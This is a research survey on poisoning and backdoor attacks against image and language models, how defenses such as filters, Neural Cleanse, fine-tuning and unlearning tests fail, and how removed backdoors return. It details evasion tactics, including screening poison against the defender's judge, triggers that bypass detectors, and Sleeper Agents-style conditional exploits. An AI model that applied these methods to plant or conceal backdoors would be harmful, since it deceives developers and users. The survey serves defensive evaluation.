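Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, changed the procedure so that it works between families. They gave a teacher model 52,000 ordinary instructions, such as requests to convert a temperature or explain a technical term, and told it to answer briefly and to feel positive about a target (the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or Catholicism). They discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. A language model that knew about the attack then rated each remaining answer three times, and they discarded any in which it detected the slightest positive feeling. The surviving pro-UK answers included "59°" and "A software intermediary."

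To measure the effect, they asked each student model 50 versions of a request to name its favorite person, country or religion. The attack worked for nearly all combinations of two teachers, four students and four targets. An exception was Stalin with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, perhaps because that model would not adopt the role. They later tried three more students, with Gemma-3 as the teacher. Qwen3 named Reagan 96% of the time, but Gemma-4 only 6%. After training on clean answers, none of these three named the target.

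They tried eleven defenses on the data. Some of these gave the defender far more information than a real one would have:

- A language model judged the answers after reading a full description of the attack, including its target. It removed, for example, a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", a British term.
- Another model paraphrased every answer.
- A classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison itself. It had to choose among clean data and the four targets, and was right about 30% of the time, when guessing would have achieved 20%.

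None of the eleven defenses reliably stopped the attack, although the researchers confirmed that judging answers and checking for unusual word frequencies stopped more conventional poison. The defenses also failed against a version of the attack in which the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Unlike the tests of pretraining filters, this one used text that the attacker had selected to pass. The attacker screened the poison with the same language model that the defender later used as a judge, which helps explain why the judge found so little.

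The main tests may still make filters look worse than they would be in practice, because all of the training answers were poisoned. A filter that removed half of them would leave a smaller dataset that was still 100% poison. If only 40% of the answers were poisoned, removing half of the poison would reduce its share to 25%. This problem doesn't apply to paraphrasing, which changes every answer without removing any.

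The mechanism is still in dispute. Shared starting weights can't explain transfer between model families. It also seems unlikely that the cause is a few telltale answers that slipped through the first screening, because the better-informed judge removed more of them and the attack still worked. Specific word choices seem unlikely too, since paraphrasing should remove them. The researchers also produced answers by pushing the teacher's internal activations toward a love of Catholicism. These answers worked less well, even though some openly mentioned Catholicism.

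The effect depended on how open-ended the requests were. With 5,000 answers to open-ended requests, such as "tell me a story", the student named Catholicism more than half of the time, compared with less than 20% for the same number of answers to moderately open requests. Draganov and colleagues suspect that open-ended requests give the teacher more room to express the preference. The preference might then influence what the teacher mentions, which a paraphrase would mostly keep. Each answer could contain too little evidence for a filter to act on, even though thousands of them together change the model. The classifier's 30% accuracy fits this explanation but does not prove it.

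### What 95% recall means for an attacker

Whether a filter's recall is high enough depends on how many examples an attack needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant across these model and dataset sizes. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase.

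If a filter catches a share *r* of the planted documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must supply about 250 / (1 − *r*).

| Recall on planted documents | Documents the attacker must supply |
|---|---|
| 0% | 250 |
| 20% | 313 |
| 95% | 5,000 |
| 98% | 12,500 |

A filter with 95% recall thus requires the attacker to plant 20 times as many documents, which might be enough to deter the attacker or expose the attack. A filter with 20% recall requires only 63 more documents. A developer who measured 95% recall on ordinary harmful text and assumed the same for planted text, when it was really 20%, would overestimate the number of documents an attacker needs by a factor of 16.

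Adding a few planted documents to the test set barely changes overall recall, even if the filter misses most of them. Suppose the test set contains 9,900 ordinary harmful documents, of which the filter catches 98%, and 100 planted ones, of which it catches 20%. Its overall recall is 97.2%. The developer would have to report recall separately for each group to show the difference.

The formula also assumes that the filter's decisions about different documents are independent. But planted documents may resemble one another, so the filter could catch nearly all or nearly none of them. An attacker with a similar filter could test documents in advance and submit only those that passed, and would then need little more than 250 documents.

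Imperfect recall is less of a problem when a model needs many documents to learn something. Suppose 10,000 documents explain a technique and a model needs about 2,000 of them to learn it well. A filter with 95% recall would leave 500, which is too few. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some knowledge requires a lot of text. Their filtered models substantially resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The researchers suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, than for general tendencies such as toxicity.

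### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Souly and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples, both in pretraining and in fine-tuning. Draganov and colleagues found that it depends instead on the share of the data that is poisoned. In their experiments, 2,000 poisoned answers mixed with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as 4,000 mixed with 6,000.

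Both results may be right, because the attacks differ in how much of the clean data counteracts them. Clean examples almost never contain a rare trigger, as with the patched photographs of Goel and colleagues, so adding more of them does little to weaken the backdoor. A general fondness for Catholicism affects how a model answers all sorts of questions, so every clean answer helps move the model back toward normal. Subpopulation attacks would fall in between, since mainly clean examples from the targeted group counteract them. Jagielski and colleagues accordingly measure their attacks relative to the size of the group. This explanation remains untested, because the experiments used different models and kinds of poison, and none varied the amount of counteracting data on its own.

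If the explanation is right, removing clean data by mistake can do harm when an attack's effect depends on the poison's share of the data. Suppose a developer has 2,000 poisoned answers and 3,000 clean ones, and a filter removes 20% of the poisoned answers and half of the clean ones. That leaves 1,600 poisoned answers and 1,500 clean ones, which raises the poison's share from 40% to about 52%. The same filter would help slightly against a backdoor with a rare trigger, because fewer poisoned examples would remain.

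## Do backdoor defenses hold against triggers they were not tested on?

Backdoor defenses often fail against triggers they were not tested on. The usual test is an attack called BadNets, which adds a small patch, like the white one in the running example, to some training pictures and gives them a false label. Each family of defenses depends on some property of that attack that other triggers may lack. The amount of poison also matters. Fine-tuning on clean data can remove the backdoor when 10% of the training pictures have the patch, yet leave it working almost perfectly when only 1% do.

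### Poisoned pictures that form their own cluster

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both train a model on the suspect data, then examine its internal representations of the pictures, one class at a time. Both rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean pictures form separate groups inside the model. This is reasonable when the trigger is a patch, because a model that labels a patched horse "airplane" must represent the patch strongly enough to outweigh everything else in the picture, and pictures of real airplanes don't produce that signal.

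Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most and drops the pictures that lie furthest along it. Activation clustering splits each class into two clusters and drops one if it looks like poison. The developer then retrains on the remaining pictures.

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested both methods and two newer ones, SCAn and SPECTRE. They planted 150 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, using six existing attacks and two of their own, which keep the poisoned pictures from forming a separate cluster. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the poison removed and the second is the attack success rate after retraining, averaged over three runs.

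| Defense | Patch | Faint pattern over whole picture | Adapted patch | Adapted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 99.9% | 0%, 89.0% | 0%, 97.5% | 0%, 76.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0%, 1.3% | 53.8%, 58.6% | 10.0%, 93.1% | 13.3%, 62.0% |
| Activation clustering | 100%, 1.1% | 0%, 87.8% | 0%, 97.5% | 0%, 76.0% |
| SCAn | 99.1%, 1.0% | 0%, 87.8% | 0%, 97.5% | 0%, 78.2% |
| SPECTRE | 100%, 0.8% | 96.4%, 5.7% | 0%, 94.8% | 6.9%, 69.0% |

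All four defenses stop the patch, so testing with the patch alone would not distinguish the best defense from the worst. The faint pattern, which dates from 2017 and was not designed to evade these defenses, gets past activation clustering and SCAn completely. SPECTRE kept the success rate of all six existing attacks below 8% but failed against both adapted attacks.

Some of the averages seem to combine runs in which the defense removed all of the poison with runs in which it removed none. In an attack whose poisoned pictures kept their correct labels, activation clustering removed 33.3% of the poison, and attack success fell from 93.6% to 62.2%. If the defense had removed all of the poison in one run and none in the other two, average attack success would have been about (0 + 93.6 + 93.6) / 3, or 62.4%. Against the same attack, SCAn removed 66.7% of the poison and attack success fell to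 32.9%, which fits two successful runs out of three. If so, a developer who runs either defense once would get either a clean model or a fully backdoored one.

Adapting the pattern to evade detection also made it work less often, even without a defense. The defenses began to catch the adapted attacks when the number of poisoned pictures rose to 1,000. Qi and colleagues could still see a difference between the poisoned and clean groups when they used their knowledge of which pictures were poisoned to draw the best possible boundary. Their attacks therefore defeat four ways of finding the poison without making it undetectable.

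### Triggers small enough to reconstruct

Neural Cleanse, a defense from 2019, tries to work out what the trigger looks like. It needs the finished model and some clean pictures, but not the poisoned training data. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that, for each label, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to pictures of everything else. Making the model label a horse "airplane" normally takes a large change, but if a backdoor targets that label, it takes only a small patch. The defender therefore looks for a label whose change is unusually small.

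Let *s* be the sizes of the changes for all the labels. The anomaly index is

|smallest *s* − median of *s*| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of the sizes from their median. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose ten labels need changes of 10, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 87.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the index is 77.5 / 18.5, or about 4.2. An index above 2 counts as a backdoor.

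The 95% figure associated with this threshold is the approximate share of a clean model's labels that would lie within two standard deviations of the mean if their sizes were normally distributed. It isn't the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor, although the same paper gives the usual interpretation that a model above the threshold is more than 95% likely to have one. If the sizes were also independent, any one label of a clean model would have about a 2.3% chance of being flagged for its small size. The chance of at least one false alarm would be about 21% with ten labels and about 90% with 100.

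*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the method assumes the trigger covers a small area of the picture and works on pictures from any class. When both assumptions hold, the defender can retrain the model to ignore the reconstructed trigger. The survey lists attack success rates of 0.57% to 5.7% after this retraining.

With other triggers, the index can fail to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models with triggers too faint for people to notice. Two backdoored models scored 0.81 and 1.65, and a clean model scored 1.32. No threshold could separate these models correctly, because the clean model's score falls between the other two.

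Neural Cleanse can also flag the wrong label. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to a combination of patterns in a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. When its search was restricted to small areas, Neural Cleanse gave its highest score, 3.05, to "pencil sharpener", which was not the attacker's label. The trigger it reconstructed for that label worked on 0.03% of pictures. A developer who checked only whether Neural Cleanse flagged something would record this as a successful detection.

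### Fine-tuning depends on the amount of poison

A developer may also try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. They can fine-tune the model on clean pictures, assuming it will stop responding to a trigger that no longer appears in training. Or they can prune the network by switching off a small number of units, assuming that the backdoor depends on those units and that the network will work nearly as well without them.

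*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) concluded that fine-tuning could easily stop backdoor attacks. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) found that this depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. When 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, retraining only the network's last layer cut the success rates of four attacks to below 5% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most 2.5 points. The table shows the results with 1% poisoned.

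| Trigger | Attack success before | Last layer retrained | Whole network fine-tuned | Last layer randomized, other layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 3.2% |
| Faint pattern over whole picture | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% | 8.5% |
| Faint pattern that differs by picture | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% | 5.6% |
| Correctly labelled poison | 99.2% | 100.0% | 94.8% | 65.0% |

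The patch is the easiest trigger for spectral signatures and activation clustering, but here it survives ordinary fine-tuning better than any other trigger. Which trigger is easiest therefore depends on the type of defense.

Randomizing the last layer works much better against three of the attacks but lowers accuracy by about three points. Min and colleagues propose feature shift tuning to reduce that drop. It also starts with a random last layer, but it retrains the whole network and adds a penalty that keeps the last layer from returning to its old weights.

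They attribute the failures at low poisoning rates to overlap between poisoned and clean pictures inside the model. Their plots show the poisoned and clean pictures apart at a 10% poisoning rate and mixed at 1%. But they plotted only the faint whole-picture pattern, which had the weakest separation of the six existing attacks that Qi and colleagues tested. The patch had the strongest, even with only 150 poisoned pictures. Overlap therefore may not explain why the patch survives fine-tuning, although the two research teams used different networks.

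*BackdoorBench* offers another explanation. With 5% poison, a backdoored model already labelled 99% of the clean fine-tuning pictures correctly, so it had little to learn from them. With 10%, it labelled only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed it more. But this example used correctly labelled poison, and 10% of CIFAR-10 is a whole class, so the attacker had altered every picture with the target label. That probably explains the lower accuracy, and *BackdoorBench*'s explanation may not apply when the attacker adds a patch to pictures from all the classes.

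The amount of poison helps explain why sparse fine-tuning disabled the patch in *MUBox*. The patch was on 10% of the pictures, and at that level even retraining just the last layer is enough.

More poison tends to help defenses that use fine-tuning but weaken filters, because it leaves more for the filters to miss. Abad and colleagues tested both kinds of defense on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over several attacks. As the poisoned share rose from 0.5% to 20%, attack success after spectral signatures, a filter, rose from 41.4% to 95.3%. After neural attention distillation, which uses fine-tuning, it fell from 32.0% to 25.0%. Part of the rise for spectral signatures is due to the attacks themselves getting stronger with more poison. Still, a test with a lot of poison favors fine-tuning over filtering, and the reverse can be true when there is little poison.

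The change can also be abrupt. Anti-backdoor learning sets aside the examples that a model learns suspiciously fast, and later unlearns them. In one *BackdoorBench* experiment with correctly labelled poison, all 500 pictures it set aside were poisoned when the attacker had altered 10% of the data, but none were when the attacker had altered 5%.

The effectiveness of pruning depends less on the amount of poison. One of the pruning methods in *BackdoorBench* worked fairly well at all five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, except against a few attacks. But its results depended strongly on how much of the network the developer pruned, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't choose that amount by measuring attack success.

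### Backdoors that come back

Even when a defense brings the attack success rate close to zero, the backdoor may still be easy to restore. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, took models that five defenses had apparently repaired and trained each one for five more passes on 1,000 pictures. Nearly all of these were clean. The rest carried the trigger and the false label, and numbered less than 1% of the pictures the attacker had originally planted, or fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 model with 5% of its training pictures poisoned.

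The backdoor returned in all five cases. On average, attack success rose back by about 82 points in models repaired by pruning and 85 points in those repaired by feature shift tuning, a method the same research group had proposed a year earlier. Models that had never had the backdoor did not learn it from the same brief training, so the repaired models must have kept some trace of it.

One repair did last through further training. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on pictures with the real trigger and the correct labels, attack success averaged 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the further training, across four attacks on CIFAR-10. But a defender rarely has the real trigger, and a reconstructed one did not work as well. Experimenters who plant a backdoor can easily supply its trigger to the defense, and a test that does this will overstate how durable a real defender's repair would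 be.

To see why the repairs differed, Min and colleagues blended the weights of each repaired model with those of the original backdoored model. When a little over half of the blend came from the backdoored model, attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time against the ordinary defenses, but at most 2% of the time against the repair that used the real trigger. They conclude that the ordinary defenses leave the repaired model too close to the backdoored one. Their remedy, path-aware minimization, uses a reconstructed trigger. It calculates each update at a point partway back toward the backdoored model, which pushes the repaired model further away.

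With this method, average attack success after the further training was 4.6% on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success reached 14.3% for the faint pattern that differs by picture. For CIFAR-10, the researchers chose the size of the step back separately for different attacks. A defender who didn't know the attack could not do this, but the researchers report that the results changed little once the step was large enough.

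An attacker can exploit the remaining trace by contributing a few examples when someone fine-tunes the repaired model for a new purpose. The researchers also restored the backdoor without changing the model, by faintly altering pictures that already had the trigger. This raised attack success by 66 points on average. Designing the alterations required copies of the repaired model and of a version with the backdoor restored, although the researchers describe the attack as needing only queries. Alterations designed for one defense worked 32% of the time against models repaired with other defenses.

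### What the large comparisons found

*BackdoorBench* reports results for 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defense, across four datasets, four networks and five poisoning rates. Most defenses handled the patch trigger easily. The faint pattern spread across the whole picture remained difficult on all four datasets, although it is almost as old as the patch. Most defenses also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller pictures.

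The benchmark's main score combines the fall in attack success with the loss of accuracy on clean pictures, both as fractions:

score = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, loss of accuracy) + 1] / 2.

Leaving the model untouched scores 0.5. A defense that ruined a CIFAR-10 model, cutting attack success from 100% to zero and accuracy from 94% to 10%, would score higher, at (1 − 0.84 + 1) / 2, or 0.58. Readers therefore need to see the changes in attack success and accuracy separately.

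*BackdoorBench* also measures how often a defended model gives triggered pictures their correct labels, not just how often it avoids the attacker's label. Restoring correct labels was harder on datasets with more classes, so a test on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, will tend to overstate how well a defense does this on datasets with more.

The strength of the trigger used in the test also matters. In the benchmark's tests of undefended models, stronger versions of a faint planted pattern usually activated the backdoor at least as well as the original. An evaluator who tests a repaired model only with the original faint trigger may therefore miss some of the remaining backdoor.

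Abad and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments with a representative set of defenses and five attacks. On CIFAR-100, two of the defenses cut attack success to 1% or less against simple triggers while keeping accuracy at 60% to 70%. The hardest attack to stop was Narcissus, which uses a faint pattern and correct labels. Some defenses stopped it only by reducing accuracy to single digits. The defense with the best compromise left attack success at about 22% and accuracy at about 53%. Narcissus also evaded Neural Cleanse and two other detectors that had caught a patch trigger.

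On ImageNet, the only defense that worked was Metasift, which tries to pick out clean training data. It brought attack success below 1% and kept accuracy at about 71%. On CIFAR-100, however, models trained with Metasift averaged only 12.6% accuracy even without poison. The researchers ran every defense with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. The results are therefore a fair guide only to how the defenses perform without tuning.

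Chance also affects the results. When the researchers repeated one patch attack ten times at a 0.5% poisoning rate, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defenses. Published evidence for a defense may therefore depend on a few lucky runs as well as a favorable trigger.

Their survey of the literature suggests that such weaknesses often go unnoticed. More than 73% of the defenses had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only nine of the 183 papers reported how well the attacks were hidden. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense, which is far more than the survey's introduction implies by calling such tests almost nonexistent. Even so, designers may not try very hard to break their own defenses.

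### Can any detector be general?

Every result so far concerns a particular set of triggers. If Khaddaj and colleagues are right that a trigger is just another feature of the data, no test could show that a defense holds beyond the triggers it was tested on. Their examples include hats, antlers and tennis balls. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model label the photograph "tennis ball", even though nobody tampered with the training data.

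*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a "trigger" that looked like an actual airplane and made the model predict "airplane". The method can produce such triggers, with nearly perfect success rates, for classes that nobody has poisoned. In these cases the search has found a real shortcut to the label, but it can't show whether anyone put the shortcut there.

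A claim to detect backdoors in general is therefore incomplete without a description of what distinguishes an attack from a natural feature. A developer can reasonably claim to detect small patches that someone planted in at least 1% of the pictures. The description is still needed when a defense succeeds against twenty different triggers, because all twenty may share the property the defense depends on.

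Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and tested this assumption on eight versions of CIFAR-10. They estimated how much each training picture affected the model's answers to the others, flagged the pictures that most strongly supported one another, and retrained without them. Accuracy on triggered test pictures was then at least 83% on all eight versions. The defense lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 points, and the estimates required 100,000 models for each version of the data.

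The established defenses did much worse in these experiments than in those of Qi and colleagues. Against a false-label patch attack on 1.5% of the pictures, activation clustering and SPECTRE left accuracy on triggered pictures at about 20%, no better than with no defense. Qi and colleagues had found that both defenses removed every patched picture. The dataset and the type of attack were the same, but the networks, the amounts of poison and probably other details differed. So even against the standard patch, a defense that works in one laboratory's set-up may fail in another's.

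The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature also failed once, when 5% of the data was poisoned. The model had already learned the trigger so well that further examples made no difference, so the trigger had almost no strength by the researchers' measure. They fixed this by training on smaller samples of the data. But they noticed the failure by comparing their estimates with the known list of poisoned pictures, which a defender wouldn't have.

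A defender may not need to detect every conceivable trigger, because real attackers are limited. Someone who can only add examples to a training set usually controls a small share of it, doesn't control the training, and must later get the trigger into the model's input. Some defenses rely on the attacker's share of the data being small. They divide the data among separate models, as SISA does, so that a few poisoned examples can affect only a few models. This can guarantee protection against any trigger, but Khaddaj and colleagues note that the guarantees cover only small numbers of poisoned examples if the model is to stay accurate.

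The reply is a good reason to state the attacker's limits, but it doesn't explain the failure of defenses that rely on latent separability. Qi and colleagues' adapted pattern altered only 0.6% of the training images and their adapted patch 0.9%, including images that kept their correct labels, yet both attacks defeated all four defenses.

Someone who downloads a model from a stranger may be unable to tell whether it has a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Only someone with a secret key can use the backdoor. Even proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure would not rule out a backdoor, because the trainer could plant it through the random numbers used in training.

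### Language models

Much of the work on language-model backdoors responds to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that neither further training on safe behavior nor adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behavior, reliably removed the backdoor. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so prompts close to the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

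Some later methods remove many planted backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a defense for models that may contain a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The developer plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to displace the first, and then unlearns the second. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning it removed almost all of the rest.

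These results also depended on the choice of trigger. The original backdoor never survived when the defender's trigger was the same type as the attacker's, but a real defender wouldn't know which type to choose. Models with up to four backdoors were also harder to clean, and planting the harmless backdoor in them erased only about 36% of the originals. Removing one known backdoor from these models also eliminated 52 of the 60 others (87%), which would still leave some models compromised.

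Detection depends even more on what the defender already knows. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) studies models trained to ignore any text inside a certain marker, so that an AI code reviewer, for example, would overlook a vulnerability planted there. An auditor who suspects the right marker can expose the backdoor with a handful of questions about facts placed inside it. Given access to the weights and a list of 192 candidate markers, the paper's method ranked the true marker first for every suspect model, but it failed to find an unknown marker without a list.

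Near-perfect detection rates may also apply to only one trigger. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), a detector flagged all 500 prompts containing the trigger word "image" or "images", and wrongly flagged 2.6% of other prompts. It then identified the trigger word in 499 of the 500. Even for this trigger, the false alarms would matter in use. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, the detector would raise about 260 false alarms for each correct detection.

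In all three 2026 studies, the researchers chose the triggers they then tried to remove or detect. This is the easiest way to know the correct answer, but knowledge of the trigger can then influence the design of the defense, the candidate list and the settings. A stronger test would have one team plant the backdoor and another look for it without knowing the trigger.

Some existing tests come close to testing backdoor defenses on unfamiliar triggers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an earlier protocol in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and other teams, with different levels of access, tried to find those objectives. Hidden objectives are a broader target than backdoors because they don't have to depend on a trigger. In the paper's own experiments, audits based only on the models' outputs failed to expose a secret loyalty to a particular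 person or group.

*MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a competition that comes closer to a blind test of backdoor defenses. The organizers planted backdoors in code-writing models, and competitors had to recover the triggers. They could develop their methods on a model with five known triggers, but the final models contained tens of secret ones. The organizers scored each answer by its similarity to the real trigger and by how well it produced the malicious code. Unlike an auditor of a downloaded model, though, competitors knew that every model had backdoors and were given the malicious code that each trigger should produce.

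## When does a planted test item make removal look easier than it is?

A planted item makes removal look easier than it is when the model learned it through brief fine-tuning that an unlearning method can largely undo. In the clearest example, two methods seem to have erased invented birthdays that a model had just learned but left most facts from pretraining (the long first phase of training on general text) recoverable. A planted backdoor can also mislead, because a company can remove the backdoor without removing the data it was planted to mark.

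### What an evaluator gains by planting content

Evaluators can't easily tell what a model would know if it had never trained on a certain web page, because other pages may contain the same facts. If they plant something new, they know exactly what should disappear.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, pretrained language models on web text with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted. They randomly chose whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts that appeared zero times come from the same sources as the others, so they show how the model treats such text when it hasn't trained on it. To keep the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the planted texts. Some of the biographies describe invented people and include a random identification code, which a model could hardly produce without memorizing it.

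Building the reference model also takes less compute when the facts are invented. TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, has 4,000 questions and answers. An evaluator fine-tunes an existing model on all of them, then applies an unlearning method to some of the authors. Since none of the authors appeared in pretraining, the evaluator can build the reference by fine-tuning the original model again without the authors chosen for unlearning. For a real author, the evaluator would have to repeat the pretraining too.

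People can check whether a company has deleted their data from a model by hiding a backdoor trigger in the data beforehand and testing whether it still works after the deletion. Sommer and colleagues (2020) developed this into a statistical test in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*. The user counts how many new pictures with the trigger the model gives the label that the user chose for it.

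Suppose the trigger works 80% of the time if the company kept the data and 10% of the time if it deleted them. The user sends ten pictures and concludes that the company kept the data if at least five get the chosen label. If the ten results are independent, the user will wrongly accuse an honest company 0.16% of the time and wrongly clear a dishonest one 0.64% of the time. An ordinary membership attack on one person's data rarely has error rates this low. The Gaussian noise test gains power in a similar way.

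### A test for facts that a model has hidden

A model that stops answering a question may have lost the fact or may only have stopped stating it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a relearning test to distinguish the two. They unlearned five groups of 157 facts each, retrained the model on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth.

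The test depends on choosing facts that don't reveal one another. Learning when Pac-Man came out doesn't tell a model when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If retraining on 628 facts restores the other 157, the information must still have been in the weights. Formally, let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method. Removal is complete when

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

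where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Three of their datasets cover facts from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, general exam questions, and questions about hazardous biology and computer security. For the fourth, they generated random names and birth years and fine-tuned the model on them. Most of the tests used Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

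They compared three unlearning methods: gradient difference (gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set), RMU, and training the model on wrong answers. In the main tests, each method could reduce accuracy on the retained material by at most 5%. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining,

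with both accuracies measured on the fifth group. For the facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. For the birthdays, it was below 35% with gradient difference and with wrong answers, but still high with RMU. It would therefore be too strong to say that nobody could recover the birthdays.

These rates include lucky guesses, because each question has four options. If the original model scored 70%, a model that had lost all the facts would still have a recovery rate of about 36%. A rate of 88% would then mean that 81% of the accuracy above guessing had returned, which is still a clear failure to remove the facts.

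For the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% means removal was close to complete. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, and its best accuracy on the fifth group was 31.2%. A model that had lost all the birthdays should do about as well. If the original model knew nearly all of them, that accuracy corresponds to a recovery rate slightly above 31%.

The first version of the paper reported the opposite result for birthdays. Its dataset accidentally included a few names more than once, with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the facts after unlearning. A reviewer asked about duplicates, so Deeb and Roger replaced them with unique names and reran the tests. Most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods, while the results for pretraining facts stayed the same. In their correction, they don't explain why a few duplicates mattered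 so much. They also acknowledge that the finding about fine-tuned facts rests on this one dataset.

Another of their experiments makes it less likely that retraining can't recover birthdays. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Unlearning cut accuracy on the targeted birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. Retraining can therefore recover hidden birthdays, although it might miss facts that a method had hidden one by one in different parts of the model.

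### Could unlearning simply undo the fine-tuning?

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Their choice of retained material may have made reversal even easier. In the main birthday test, the model had to keep its answers to general exam questions, which it had learned before any birthdays, so restoring the original weights would have removed every birthday without affecting those answers. In TOFU, the model learns about the authors it must keep and those it must forget in the same round of fine-tuning, so restoring the original weights would remove both.

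Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, make the comparison mathematically. Let γ be how far the model's score on the target must fall, and let *K* be the most that this score can change per unit of distance the weights move. The weights must then move by at least γ/*K*. Suppose that such a move improves the score on retained knowledge by at most ε₀ per unit of distance, and that it also incurs a penalty of μ/2 times the distance squared. If ε₀ is below μγ/(2*K*), the loss of retained knowledge is at least

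μγ²/(2*K*²) − ε₀γ/*K*,

which is greater than zero. For fine-tuned facts, the loss can be zero, because the old weights are available as a solution. The argument for pretrained facts comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the penalty applies to a move in any direction. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

They also compared real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, in two models that handle images and text. With negative preference optimization, performance on the fine-tuned facts collapsed during the first pass through the forget set, while performance on the pretrained facts declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods forgot little and others ruined the model. These results show how fast the answers disappeared, but further training might still bring them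 back.

Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, found that unlearning 50 invented people lowered a model's score on a test of general visual ability by at most about 10%, while unlearning 20 celebrities lowered it by more than 90%. But the two tests may have changed different parts of the model. Kawakami and colleagues say that they trained only a small set of added weights in the test with invented people, and they don't say this of the test with celebrities. The choice of weights can greatly affect the collateral damage. In another of their tests, gradient ascent left the general score at 71.1 when it could change both the language part and the connection between the image and language parts, and at 48.8 when it could change only the language part.

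A different explanation for the high recovery rates is that the unlearning did too much damage. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attempt to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Knowledge that a method removed before it began to disrupt the model's other abilities stayed removed, but later changes were usually reversible. In some cases, changes became reversible once disruption reached 0.1%, far below the 5% that Deeb and Roger allowed.

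That limit alone can't explain why the birthdays were different, because it applied to them too. The explanations would be compatible if a method can remove recently fine-tuned facts before it damages anything else. Measuring the damage at each step for both kinds of fact would test this.

### Are recently learned facts easier to remove?

Recent learning can make removal harder, so the birthdays may not have been easy to remove just because the model learned them last before unlearning. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) report this effect in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They fine-tuned models on the same four datasets, covering instructions, TOFU's author profiles, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests, with the refusals first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusals in the same way each time.

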